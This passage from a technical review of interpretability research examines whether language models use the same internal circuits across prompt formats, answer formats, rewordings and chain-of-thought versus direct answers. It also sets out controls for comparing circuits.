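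With concept vectors, the prompt determined the output language. When the team wrote the conflicting prompts in Spanish, concept vectors from English antonyms pushed the model towards Spanish antonyms. Across all four models, concept vectors from different formats also produced more similar probability distributions than function vectors did, as measured by KL divergence (which is 0 for identical distributions). This difference between concept and function vectors was larger for multiple choice than for French.

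Concept vectors have weaker causal effects than function vectors. Function vectors had larger effects when the extraction format matched the prompt, and they can trigger a task on a bare query, where concept vectors have almost no effect. In the patching experiments, which try to restore a task that the examples no longer show, the concept heads never appeared among the top five heads. Opiełka and colleagues conclude that function vectors can start a task, while concept vectors can only strengthen one that the prompt already contains. Strengthening it required multiplying the concept vectors by 10 or 15.

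The heads with the largest causal effect on an answer are therefore not necessarily the ones that encode the task independently of format. Selecting heads by patching may yield a representation of "antonyms in multiple choice", while selecting them by similarity may yield a representation of "antonyms" that is less tied to format but has little effect on the model's answers. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that the concept heads might detect the task and pass it to the function vector heads, or might form a separate backup circuit.

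The format information in a vector may be regular enough to remove. *From Stories to Features* (2026) studied a different kind of concept vector, for 1,036 pairs of opposing concepts. Changing the prompt format rotated these vectors in much the same way for every concept. Ten directions accounted for 71–75% of the movement, compared with 0.2–0.3% for random movement.

### How a model turns an answer into a letter

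In the Egypt example, multiple choice adds a step in which the model maps Cairo, the second option, to the letter B. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) gives the most detailed current account of this process. It studies Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B on school science questions and a simple colour-copying task.

Wong and colleagues trained probes to predict the winning option from the residual stream at several points after the list of options. In ordinary prompts, the second option is always B, so a probe that predicts "B" could be detecting either the position or the letter. They therefore shuffled the letters without moving the options or retraining the probes. If the winning option is still second but is now labeled C, a probe that detects position will predict "B" and one that detects letters will predict "C".

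At the line break after the last option, the probes could decode the position of the winning option from the middle layers, but not its letter. Near the point where the model answers, they could decode the letter from the late layers, but not the position. The model seems to choose an option by its content as soon as it has read the list, and to look up the letter only when it is about to answer.

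Patching supports the second step more fully than the first. Wong and colleagues changed only the part of the residual stream that the winner probes read. This had almost no effect at the end of the options but a strong effect at the opening bracket just before the answer. So the early choice can be read at the end of the options, but that copy doesn't control the answer.

The models also seem to mark each option as right or wrong while reading, and these marks affect the answer. A separate probe found a "correct" direction at the line break after each option. Restoring the original values along this direction, matched by letter, recovered 75–87% of the original letter's logit advantage in Llama and 38–45% in Qwen. Matching them by content instead had little effect or a negative one. Exactly how the marks lead to a letter is still unclear.

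*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) had earlier located the last step more precisely by patching states at the final token. Attention in one to three middle layers determined the letter, and a few later heads then raised its probability. Much the same layers mattered across datasets of different difficulty, so this step seems fairly independent of the question. With unusual labels such as Q, Z, R and X, two of the three main models initially favoured A, B, C or D and switched to the right symbols only in late layers.

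A model can know the answer but fail to choose its letter. All the models that Wiegreffe and colleagues tested could name a colour stated in the prompt with 100% accuracy, but some did badly when they had to choose the letter for that colour.

Multiple choice can also make a task easier, because the model only has to recognise the answer. *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (2026) tested 18 models on mythological motifs from ten cultures. Probes identified the right answer with 0.79 accuracy, the models chose it from a list with 0.67 accuracy, and they produced it in free text with 0.26 accuracy. The paper attributes most of the loss to generation. However, a model could choose well from a list without using the process it would need to recall the answer unaided.

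### Ratings and yes/no judgements

Developers often use language models to grade text, and the verdict can depend on the answer format. In one case, Gemma-3-12B rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake as 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) reports this example and looks for the cause inside five instruction-tuned models with 7 to 27 billion parameters.

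They compared ratings from 1 to 5 with labels such as "Yes" and "No". The five tasks were to judge a sentence's grammar, whether one sentence follows from another (*entailment*), how similar two sentences are, how helpful a reply is and how positive a review is. To find a circuit, they paired inputs with opposite right answers, such as a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence, and estimated how much each edge contributed to the difference in output:

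score = (sender's state on one input − its state on the other) · (gradient at the receiver).

This approximates patching without a separate run for every edge. For ratings, the output was the probability-weighted average, so a model that assigns 50% probability each to 3 and 4 has an output of 3.5. In 21 of 25 model-task combinations, restoring at most 200 edges recovered nearly all of the difference in rating.

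Feldhus and colleagues use the term *latent evaluator* for the part that the rating and label circuits share, and *task formatters* for the parts specific to one format. For grammar in Gemma-3-12B, 3 of the 17 attention heads they analysed belonged to both circuits, 9 only to the rating circuit and 5 only to the label circuit. The circuits overlapped mainly in the middle-to-late layers and diverged near the output. In the final layers, the rating circuit for sentence similarity shared less with the yes/no circuit for the same task than with the rating circuits for other tasks.

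Two circuits can overlap without the shared part doing the judging, so testing its role requires an intervention. Ablating the shared part made the models' judgements collapse. In four of the five models, it also damaged factual knowledge less than ablating an equally large random set of components, in all but one of the 20 comparisons. The damage was still considerable in some cases. For example, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on clinical questions fell from 78% to 48%, while random ablation reduced it to 20%.

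A stronger test moves a judgement between formats. Feldhus and colleagues saved the latent evaluator's states from a prompt that received a high rating and patched them into a label prompt that received a negative answer. The table shows how often the answer became positive. An asterisk marks results from 26 or fewer pairs.

| Model | Grammar | Entailment | Similarity | Reviews | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
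| Qwen2.5-7B | 100%* | 99% | 100% | 66% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25%* | 4% | – | 0% | 22%* |
| Gemma-3-12B | 15% | 4% | 50% | 0% | 8%* |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 92%* | 4% | 5% | 31% | 41% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0% | 1% | 97% | 1% | 5%* |

The transfer worked very well in Qwen2.5-7B, but in 11 of the 24 combinations it changed fewer than 10% of the answers. It rarely worked in the other direction. In all but two combinations, patching states from a positive label prompt into a rating prompt raised fewer than 7% of ratings to 4 or 5.

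Feldhus and colleagues argue that the judgement is stable and that the formatters often fail to pass it on. They acknowledge that the shared components might instead hold the judgement in a format-specific form, but they point out that a steering direction from one task works on another. In Qwen2.5-7B, for instance, a direction from grammar ratings raised the average entailment rating from 2.75 to 4.94. But both of those prompts asked for ratings. A direction from yes/no prompts about similarity lowered the average similarity rating from 2.86 to 2.08, and it barely changed the rating in the two largest models.

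If the model represented the judgement independently of format, that representation should have still worked after the change. The failures look more like the results for function vectors, where the same heads matter in both formats but produce different outputs. There is good evidence that the formats share components, but convincing evidence that they encode the judgement in the same way exists only for Qwen2.5-7B, and only from ratings to labels.

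The wording of the prompts could also account for some of the difference between the circuits. As a control, the team reworded the rating instructions and traced the circuits again. For entailment in Qwen2.5-7B, the edges of the new circuit overlapped with those of the original by 74.9%. Circuits from two halves of the same data overlapped by 65–70%, and random sets of edges by less than 5%, so rewording changed this circuit no more than resampling did. In Gemma-3-12B, the overlap after rewording was lower, at about 54%.

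Renaming the parts of the prompt had a larger effect. When "Premise" and "Hypothesis" became "Statement A" and "Statement B" and the question also changed, the overlap in Qwen2.5-7B fell to 52.4%. Across the tasks and models, this kind of change typically lowered the overlap by another 10–25 points. The rating and yes/no prompts also have different labels, "Rating:" and "Answer:", so some of the divergence that Feldhus and colleagues attribute to the answer format may come from the labels.

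### Answers in another language

Changing the language can greatly affect accuracy. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (de Varda, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 base models on the same sums written in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. For each language, it compared the 1% of MLP units that contributed most to the answers with the top 1% for digits.

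| Format | Median accuracy | Jaccard overlap with the digit circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 |

An overlap of 0.145 means that the two circuits share about a quarter of their units, while random sets would overlap by only about 0.005. Models with more overlap were also more accurate in English and Spanish. Within a model, the sums it got right usually relied more on the digit circuit than the sums it got wrong. When a model barely used that circuit, it almost always failed, but using it did not guarantee success. Because the question changes along with the answer here, some failures may occur while the model is reading the numbers.

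When only the output language changes, the mechanism that determines the answer's content can be largely separate from the one that determines its language. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) found that largely the same small set of late heads encodes the output language for French, German, Italian and Spanish. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) tested this separation in a model that names shapes in images. Patching 16 "language heads" changed the language of the answer in 95.3% of cases and never changed the shape. Patching a different group, the "gaze heads", could change the shape without ever changing the language.

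The summed output of the gaze heads also barely changed when the model answered in a different language. Its cosine similarity was 0.95 between two languages, compared with 0.50 between two different images in the same language. Heads with a strong causal effect can therefore be almost independent of the output language. However, these heads carry the content of the answer, unlike function vectors, which carry the task.

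## Does rewording a prompt change the circuit, or only the measurement of it?

If a researcher finds one circuit with instructions and a different one with examples, the difference may have little to do with elicitation. Any change of wording might change the circuit, or the search might return a different circuit each time. For example, when Nam and colleagues changed only the random seed, many heads took on new roles. Several studies from 2026 help separate these explanations by keeping the form of elicitation fixed and changing something smaller, such as the phrasing, the names or the order of a list.

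### Testing a circuit on another version of its task

Rai and colleagues wrote 32 versions of four tasks: addition, completing a repeated sequence of names, *indirect object identification*, and *entity binding*. In indirect object identification, the model has to continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In entity binding, the prompt states which object is in which box and then asks what one box contains. Each comparison changed one feature of the prompt. For example, the names became "Person X" and "Person Y", the list of boxes grew from two to eight, or "10 + 50 =" became "What is the addition of 20 and 40? Answer:".

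For every version, the team searched for a circuit containing 5% of the model's edges and measured its faithfulness on other versions. The *shortfall* compares two circuits on the same prompts:

shortfall from i to j = f(circuit i's rival, circuit j, on prompts j) − f(circuit i on prompts j)

If, on version j's prompts, version j's own circuit scores 0.90 and version i's circuit scores 0.70, the shortfall is 0.20. To set a noise floor, Rai and colleagues repeatedly drew two random resamples of the test prompts and recorded the difference between the same circuit's scores on them. The median floor was 0.056. They counted a transfer as a failure only if the shortfall exceeded the larger of the two versions' floors.

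The results cover GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Task | Pairs of versions | Transfer both ways | Transfer one way | Transfer neither way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

One of the largest failures to transfer is in entity binding in Qwen, with eight objects in the list. On questions about the eighth object, the circuit found with those questions scores 0.93, but the circuit found with questions about the first object scores 0.27. The first-object circuit scores at least 0.68 on questions about each of the first seven objects, so it isn't poor in general. On questions about the first object, the eighth-object circuit does at least as well as the first-object circuit. The eighth-object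 circuit may contain everything the model needs for the first object and more, or the two mechanisms may partly overlap.

The next table compares this case with two others. Each cell in the last two columns gives the faithfulness of a version's own circuit and then the faithfulness of the other version's circuit.

| Change | Model | Jaccard overlap | On the first version | On the second version |
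|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum in symbols, sum in words | Llama | 0.35 | 0.93, 0.90 | 0.97, 1.00 |
| Names, letters | Llama | 0.38 | 0.90, 0.79 | 0.92, 0.78 |
| First object, eighth object | Qwen | 0.41 | 0.80, 1.22 | 0.93, 0.27 |

The pair with the lowest overlap transfers almost perfectly, so judging by overlap would have led to the wrong answer here. Across all 136 pairs, the median overlap was 0.54 when both circuits transferred, 0.55 when one did and 0.45 when neither did.

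The 86 one-way results are also weaker evidence than they look. On one task, no circuit lost more than 0.03, yet two of the five pairs count as one-way because the noise floor is so low. That floor includes only the variation from the choice of test prompts. A second search on new prompts from the same version would return a somewhat different circuit, which might fall short too. A weak circuit can produce a one-way result by itself, because it scores badly on the other version's prompts, while its score on its own version's prompts is easy for the other circuit to match.

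Failure in both directions is harder to explain that way. Three of the seven cases involve replacing names with letters, which failed in both directions in all three models. Three more involve the object's position in the list, and the last compares prompts with three people to prompts with an extra sentence. No pair that differed only in phrasing, word order or punctuation failed in both directions.

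### One circuit can contain two mechanisms

Rai and colleagues also searched for a single circuit on a dataset that was half addition and half entity binding. The table shows the result in Llama, where all three circuits have the same number of edges.

| Prompts used in the search | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
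| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each single-task circuit is nearly useless for the other task, but the circuit from the mixture works for both. The search that produced it mostly merged parts of the two single-task circuits. Of its edges, 28% appear in both of those circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the binding circuit and 2% in neither.

High faithfulness therefore shows that the circuit's edges are enough to restore the output, but not that they form a single mechanism, because any one prompt may use only some of them. The search averages each edge's score over all the prompts, so edges that matter only for addition and edges that matter only for binding can both end up in the circuit. A researcher who pooled instructions and few-shot prompts could likewise get one circuit that scores well on both, even if the model used a different mechanism for each.

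Merging doesn't always happen. With a cruder way of scoring edges, the circuit from the same mixture scored 0.71 on addition and only 0.08 on entity binding.

To avoid merging, Rai and colleagues propose *data-driven circuit discovery*, which sorts the prompts into groups before searching for circuits. Their version has four steps:

1. Score every edge separately on each prompt.
2. For each prompt, mark the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total score.
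3. Compress these marks into 20 numbers per prompt and use a clustering algorithm to group similar prompts.
4. Search for a separate circuit in each group.

When the data contained different tasks, every group contained prompts from only one task. The method was less reliable at separating versions of the same task. In the seven pairs where neither circuit transferred, 87–100% of the prompts fell into groups made up mostly of one version. But the groups' circuits clearly separated the two versions in only four of those pairs, and randomly formed groups showed a boundary in two. For the other pairs, clustering did not consistently reveal more structure than random grouping.

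Rai and colleagues set the number of groups the algorithm formed within a task, and any errors in the edge scores carry over into the clustering. They treat the groups as hypotheses about where mechanisms differ. If the method were applied to a mixture of instructions and few-shot prompts, it could separate them by elicitation, but transfer tests would still have to confirm that the mechanisms differ.

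### Templates whose circuits barely overlap

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) makes the strongest claim that wording changes the circuit. One of its tasks is subject-verb agreement, in which the model should prefer a singular verb after "The book on the table" and a plural verb after "The books on the table". Wu et al. found a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts written in several sentence templates.

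In GPT-2 Small, the templates formed two groups, with circuits overlapping substantially within each group and almost not at all between them. The overlap within groups suggests that the split isn't just random error in the search. Wu and colleagues also found that circuits depended on the template in Pythia-160M, and in both models for indirect object identification and a number-comparison task.

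They also tried to make the search itself more stable. The standard method, EAP-IG, scores an edge much as Feldhus and colleagues did, by multiplying the change in its state by a gradient (the sensitivity of the output to that state). It averages the gradient over small steps from one prompt to another. Suppose that in the first of two steps, the state stays at 0 and the gradient is 4. In the second, the state rises to 10 but the gradient is 0. The standard score is 10 × (4 + 0) / 2 = 20, even though the output was not sensitive to the state while the state was changing. The new method, CEAP, multiplies each gradient by the change during that step, which gives 4 × 0 + 0 × 10 = 0.

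With CEAP, circuits from fresh samples of the same template overlapped at least as much as they did with the standard method, but circuits still differed between templates. Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can phrase a task in countless ways. Changing a model's behaviour through a circuit could also fail on a new phrasing. In one example, they patched a circuit from another prompt to encourage plural verbs, but the model moved towards singular verbs.

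They also examined models that OpenAI researchers had trained to have few nonzero weights, because this sparsity might force different templates to share a circuit. Overlap between templates rose as the weights became sparser. But overlap between different tasks also rose, by a comparable amount for one of the two coding tasks, so the models may have been reusing the same parts regardless of task.

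Most of this evidence comes from comparing lists of edges in small models. Two lists can differ considerably even when the circuits they describe can perform each other's function, as with the addition circuits.

### Evidence for a stable core

Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, searched for the circuit behind the answer to a single prompt. Their results suggest that search errors can be large. In one example from indirect object identification, scoring edges on a prompt didn't produce a faithful circuit for that prompt, but scoring them on other prompts from the task did. Wu and Barez attribute the failure to noisy gradients and to scores that don't account for how edges work in combination.

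They therefore generate nine alternatives to each prompt, find a circuit from each of the ten versions, and keep the one that best reproduces the model's behaviour on the original. They tested this with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on exam questions, which GPT-4o reworded. The circuits they kept recovered about 60% of the model's behaviour on average with 5,000 edges, 1.3% of the total. Circuits found by scoring only the original question needed about 200,000 edges to do as well. Keeping the best of ten favours circuits that do well by chance, but scores from a reworded question were clearly useful for explaining the original.

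For single prompts, Wu and Barez also had to change the measure of faithfulness, since the usual ratio becomes unstable when its denominator, the difference between the full model's score and the baseline's, is small. On one question, the full model scored −0.04 and the baseline −0.16, so the denominator was 0.12. A circuit that scored 0.10 got a faithfulness of 2.15, although it missed the full model's score by more than 0.12. The new measure counts overshooting as an error and gives this circuit 0.

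Wu and Barez compared the 500-edge circuits found in GPT-2 Small from one Mary-and-John prompt, from its alternatives, and from the task as a whole. All of the circuits shared 66 edges, whereas two random sets of 500 edges would share about 8, and a larger number of random sets essentially none. Another 23 edges appeared in every circuit except the original prompt's, so a search on that prompt alone would have missed them.

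This supports a common core but provides little evidence about rewording, because the alternatives were other prompts from the same dataset. The comparison also didn't include a circuit from an unrelated task, so some of the 66 edges could be ones that GPT-2 uses for almost any text.

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence of stability in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*. They studied subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1b and built a circuit from 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten neurons at the subject respond to plurals, the head carries the subject's number to the end of the phrase, and eight neurons there adjust the model's preference for each verb.

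The researchers found this circuit with phrases such as "The key to the cabinet" and then tested it on other kinds of sentence. *Necessity* is the share of the preference for the right verb that disappears when they replace the circuit's states with averages. *Sufficiency* is the share of the change in preference between a singular and a plural subject that they reproduce by replacing only the circuit's states with those from a sentence whose subject has the opposite number. In the original phrases, the average preference was +3.48 with the original subject and −3.48 with the opposite one. Patching only the circuit moved it to −2.29, so sufficiency was (3.48 + 2.29) / (3.48 + 3.48) = 0.83.

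| Sentence type | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase after the subject (used to find the circuit) | 78% | 83% |
| Relative clause about the subject | 86% | 89% |
| Relative clause with its own subject | 76% | 80% |
| Nothing between subject and verb | 67% | 78% |
| Sentences from Wikipedia | 73% | 82% |

States from one sentence type could also control the verb in another, but states from the simplest sentences had only a weak effect in other types. The circuit failed when Yao and colleagues added an adverb to the templates. They built the circuit partly by hand, in one model, and it covers only the main route, while another head carries some of the same information.

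Wu and colleagues found nearly disjoint circuits for agreement, while Yao and colleagues found a reusable one. Part of the conflict may come from what they measured. Wu and colleagues compared complete lists of important edges, which can include template-specific processing, whereas Yao and colleagues tested whether one small circuit still worked. But a route that every template used should appear on every list, so this difference can hardly explain an overlap near zero. Differences in the models and templates probably matter too. Testing whether the circuit from each of GPT-2 Small's two groups of templates works on the other group would help settle the question.

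### Consistency and specificity

The answer also depends on the choice of unit. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compares circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP blocks with circuits made of individual MLP neurons, across six tasks and five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. It defines a prompt's circuit as the top 10% of units for that prompt, and a task's circuit as the units that appear in at least half of the circuits for the task's 1,000 prompts.

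A circuit is *consistent* if the same units appear in it from prompt to prompt. It is *specific* if ablating it hurts performance on its own task more than ablating other tasks' circuits does.

| Unit | Median share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | Extra accuracy lost from ablating the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

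Circuits of heads and blocks are stable but do little to distinguish tasks. Circuits of neurons are more specific to a task, but they barely recur within it. A comparison of instructions and examples could therefore find that they share heads and blocks but use different neurons. The agreement circuit in Pythia-1b suggests that the same neurons can recur in a narrow task, but this wasn't typical of the six tasks.

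The same paper also tested an intermediate unit, *features*, in Gemma 2 2B. Features are directions that a separate network learns for describing the model's states. They behaved much like neurons. For indirect object identification, ablating the 256 features that recurred across prompts left accuracy at 100%, but ablating each prompt's own most important features sharply reduced the probability of the right name. The paper concludes that the recurring features encode the template, while the features that select the name vary between prompts. Averaging over prompts in one format can therefore produce a circuit for the format instead of the task.

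An invented comparison shows why overlap needs a baseline from unrelated tasks. Llama-3.2-3B has 700 heads and MLP blocks. Suppose a researcher finds two circuits for naming capitals, one with instructions and one with examples. Each has 70 components, and they share 45. Their Jaccard overlap is

45 / (70 + 70 − 45) = 0.47.

Two random sets of 70 components would share about 7, for an overlap of 7 / 133 = 0.05. The researcher's result is nine times that, but it is weak evidence for a common mechanism because circuits for *different tasks* already overlap by 0.45 to 0.49 in the Llama and Qwen models studied in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*. The result shows no more sharing than one would expect between two different tasks, such as addition and a science quiz.

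The problem is even clearer in Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 MLP blocks among its 234 components. On addition, a prompt's circuit typically has 24 components, nearly all of them MLP blocks. Any two sets of 24 blocks chosen from 26 must share at least 22, so their overlap is at least 22 / 26 = 0.85, whatever the tasks are.

The choice of search method can also affect which circuit is found more than the task does. Two standard methods applied to the same task found circuits with an average overlap of 0.23, whereas one of those methods applied to different tasks found circuits with an average overlap of 0.56. A researcher who used one method for instructions and another for examples could therefore mistake a difference between methods for a difference in elicitation.

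### Heads that pass the usual tests but do not transfer

Researchers often assign a role to a single head without comparing whole circuits. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, asked whether the usual evidence for such a role predicts that the head's output will work in another prompt. The study used three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and prompts about arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and times. It applied four tests:

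1. Ablate the head and check whether the damage is mainly to the relevant kind of prompt.
2. Train a probe to read the requested operation from the head's output.
3. After the ablation, restore the head's normal output and check whether the answer recovers.
4. Patch the head's output into a prompt that requests a different operation and check whether the model switches to the first operation.

In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ablating five heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer to questions about adding and subtracting times by 1.875 nats, compared with at most 0.486 nats for other kinds of prompt. Restoring the leading head's output over the prompt repaired 82% of the ablation damage, and a probe could read task information from these heads. By these first three tests, the leading head seems to represent the operation.

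Quirke then patched the head's output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, which raised the log-probability of the source prompt's answer by 1.209 nats. A patch from a prompt that asked for the same operation as the receiving prompt raised it by 1.338 nats, so the effect was not specific to addition. The patch had carried broad information about the source prompt.

None of the heads tested transferred the operation cleanly. But the full version of the fourth test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and prompt type, and the study doesn't give complete uncertainty estimates for it. It is also unclear how well the method detects a state that overrides a prompt's explicit request. The method recovered known function vectors when the receiving prompt left the task open, but in small transformers trained to add and subtract, it found a state that could override the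 request in only one of three training runs.

Hendel and colleagues' task vectors did override the task shown in a prompt, but each was the whole residual stream at one position, not the output of a few heads. A transferable task state might therefore exist even if no small set of heads carries it. Quirke concludes only that the first three tests can't show that a head carries such a state, not that such states are absent.

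### Controls for a convincing comparison

To claim that instructions and examples use the same circuit, or different ones, a researcher needs at least four controls.

| Control | What to do | Error it helps to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Split-half ceiling | Search separately with two halves of the same set of prompts | Mistaking search noise for a second mechanism |
| Chance level | Compare random sets of the same size | Mistaking accidental overlap for a shared mechanism |
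| Unrelated-task baseline | Find a circuit for another task in the same format | Mistaking general-purpose parts for task-specific ones |
| Transfer in both directions | Test each circuit on the other's prompts | Relying on a list of parts, or on one weak circuit |

For circuits containing 5% of the edges, Rai and colleagues measured an overlap of 0.58 between circuits found on two halves of the same data. So even if instructions and examples used the same circuit, their measured overlap would be unlikely to be near 1. Two random circuits that each contain a fraction s of the edges have an expected overlap of about s / (2 − s), or 0.026 for s = 0.05. Feldhus and colleagues also used the overlap between halves of the data and the overlap expected by chance to judge the effect of rewording their rating prompts.

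An overlap of 0.41, as for the first and eighth objects, is well above chance and well below the ceiling. Whether it is evidence of a mechanism specific to entity binding depends on the third control, the overlap between unrelated tasks. It would be good evidence if unrelated tasks overlapped by 0.10, but no evidence if they overlapped by 0.40.

Transfer scores need reference points too. In Llama, the entity-binding circuit scores 0.50 on indirect object identification, so an instruction circuit that scored 0.50 on few-shot prompts might do no better than a circuit for another task. The ceiling should be the score of a second few-shot circuit, found with different prompts, since even that circuit may lose some faithfulness. The researcher should find a circuit for each format separately and test each circuit on the other format. If both circuits score close to their ceilings and circuits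 for other tasks score much lower, the two ways of eliciting the task probably share the computation that the circuits cover, even if the circuits contain different edges.

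## Does reasoning step by step use the same computation as answering directly?

Each circuit compared so far describes one pass through a model's layers, from the prompt to the next token. A chain of thought takes many passes, often a few hundred, so its computation must differ from a direct answer's in that respect, no matter how many attention heads they share.

### What a written step adds

In the sum ((7 − 3) × 6 + 5) × 2, each operation after the first needs the result of the one before it. The intermediate results are 4, 24 and 29, and the answer is 58.

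To answer directly, the model has to produce "58" as its next token. Within a forward pass, information only moves up through the layers. A head in layer 12 can read what lower layers computed at earlier tokens, but a result from layer 20 can't go back to layer 5. The model therefore has to complete all four operations, in order, in one pass. When it reasons step by step, it writes down each result, and the written token enters the next pass at the first layer. The table shows the difference for a hypothetical model with 32 layers that needs 10 of them for each operation.

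| Operation | Direct answer | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| 7 − 3 = 4 | Layers 1–10 | One pass, then the model writes "4" |
| 4 × 6 = 24 | Layers 11–20 | A new pass that reads the "4" |
| 24 + 5 = 29 | Layers 21–30 | A new pass that reads the "24" |
| 29 × 2 = 58 | Not enough layers left | A new pass that reads the "29" |

If a model has L layers and writes T tokens before its answer, the longest possible sequence of dependent layer computations is L for a direct answer and

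L × (T + 1)

for a chain. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so writing 197 tokens first raises the limit from 32 to 6,336. This is only an upper bound, because phrases such as "Let's break it down" use up passes without adding a result. A written token is also a narrow channel, since one choice from a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens carries at most 17 bits. Later passes can read the internal states at earlier tokens as well, but they can't feed those states back into lower layers. Only a written token brings a finished result back to the first layer.

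Reasoning step by step can make a model much more accurate. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, tested the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems. The model solved 84.6% of them with a chain of thought and 8.7% when told to give only the answer.

A long sum doesn't always need many sequential steps, though. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions, but a network that adds them in pairs needs only three rounds. A model may also have memorised the answer or learned a shortcut. Limited depth also doesn't determine how the model computes each step. The forward pass that completes "24 + 5 =" in a chain could use the same components as a direct answer to that small sum. A chain would then be a series of direct answers, plus some way of keeping track of the current step.

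### How a model adds two numbers in one pass

The best-known study of a language model adding numbers without writing out steps is Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "36 + 59 =". They replaced the model's MLP blocks with a substitute built from more interpretable features, then traced how those features influenced each other and the answer.

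"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 using two parallel pathways. One estimates the sum at roughly 92. The other works out the last digit exactly, using a feature that responds when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9. Such sums always end in 5. The model combines the two results to get 95.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, then added the tens, which is the method taught in schools. The traced computation had no carrying step. The model probably learned to explain addition from written explanations and learned to do addition separately.

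A model that writes out the carrying method *before* answering may really use it, since each digit it writes can feed into the next forward pass. The model could then use different algorithms for the same sum depending on how the task is elicited. The two algorithms might still share parts, because the written step "6 + 9 = 15" could use the same feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 as the direct answer does.

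Lindsey and colleagues did find that the model reuses the feature in text that never asks for a sum. In one case, the model has to predict the year in an academic citation from the journal's volume number. If a journal began in 1960, its volume 36 appears in 1995, which is 1959 + 36. However, the method takes a lot of work, and *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) points out that researchers have applied it only to individual examples.

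### Following a chain

Two proposals from 2024 describe what a model might need besides the arithmetic. In *Iteration Head*, Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues trained small transformers on tasks that repeat one operation along a list, such as parity, which asks whether a list contains an odd number of ones. For the list 1, 0, 1, 1, the chain of steps is the running parity: 1, 1, 0, 1. To write each entry, the model needs only the previous entry and the next item in the list. Attention heads called *iteration heads* track the position in the chain to fetch the next item, and an MLP block then combines that item with the previous entry.

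A direct answer has no written position to track, so it doesn't need a head for this. The MLP block's operation could be used for both direct answers and step-by-step reasoning. These were small models trained on the tasks themselves, so it's uncertain how far large language models rely on the same arrangement.

In *How to think step-by-step*, Dutta, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied Llama 2 7B reasoning about made-up categories. They found that the attention heads that write the answer take it from several places at once, including the question, the worked examples and the chain of thought the model has just written. A model can therefore still take an answer from the question while it also takes one from its own reasoning. If both give the same answer, the chain of thought may be correct and relevant without having determined the output.

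### Features with and without a chain

A more direct approach is to give a model the same problem with and without a chain and compare its internal states. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought Think?*, did this for GSM8K using *sparse autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of features and describes each state as a combination of a few of them:

x ≈ Wz + b

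Here x is the state, the columns of W are the feature directions, b is a constant, and z gives the strength of each feature. Most entries of z are zero.

Chen and colleagues copied feature strengths from a run on a chain-of-thought prompt into a run on a plain prompt and measured the log-probability of the correct answer. In Pythia-2.8B, copying just two features raised the log-probability by more than 2.5. In the smaller Pythia-70M, copying more features mostly lowered it, by about 8 in the worst setting. The chain-of-thought prompt also left fewer neurons strongly active, especially in the larger model. Chen and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought prompting gives sufficiently large models a more modular internal structure.

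But the experiment is weak evidence about the chains of reasoning themselves. The chain prompt contained three worked examples and the plain prompt had none, so the effect could come from having examples at all. Chen and colleagues also recorded the state at the last token of the prompt, in layer 2, before the model had written any reasoning. And they trained a separate autoencoder for each kind of prompt. Feature 17 in one may be unrelated to feature 17 in the other, so exchanging features by number is hard to interpret. This might help explain why, in the larger model, randomly chosen features often worked better than those that differed most between the prompts. Chen and colleagues attribute the result to useful information being spread over many moderately active features.

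### Shared heads for arithmetic

Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) avoided some of these problems in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*. Both of their prompts contain one solved example, with reasoning in one prompt and only an answer in the other. They also took states from the chain as the model wrote it. They tested Qwen2.5-0.5B on 32 simple word problems.

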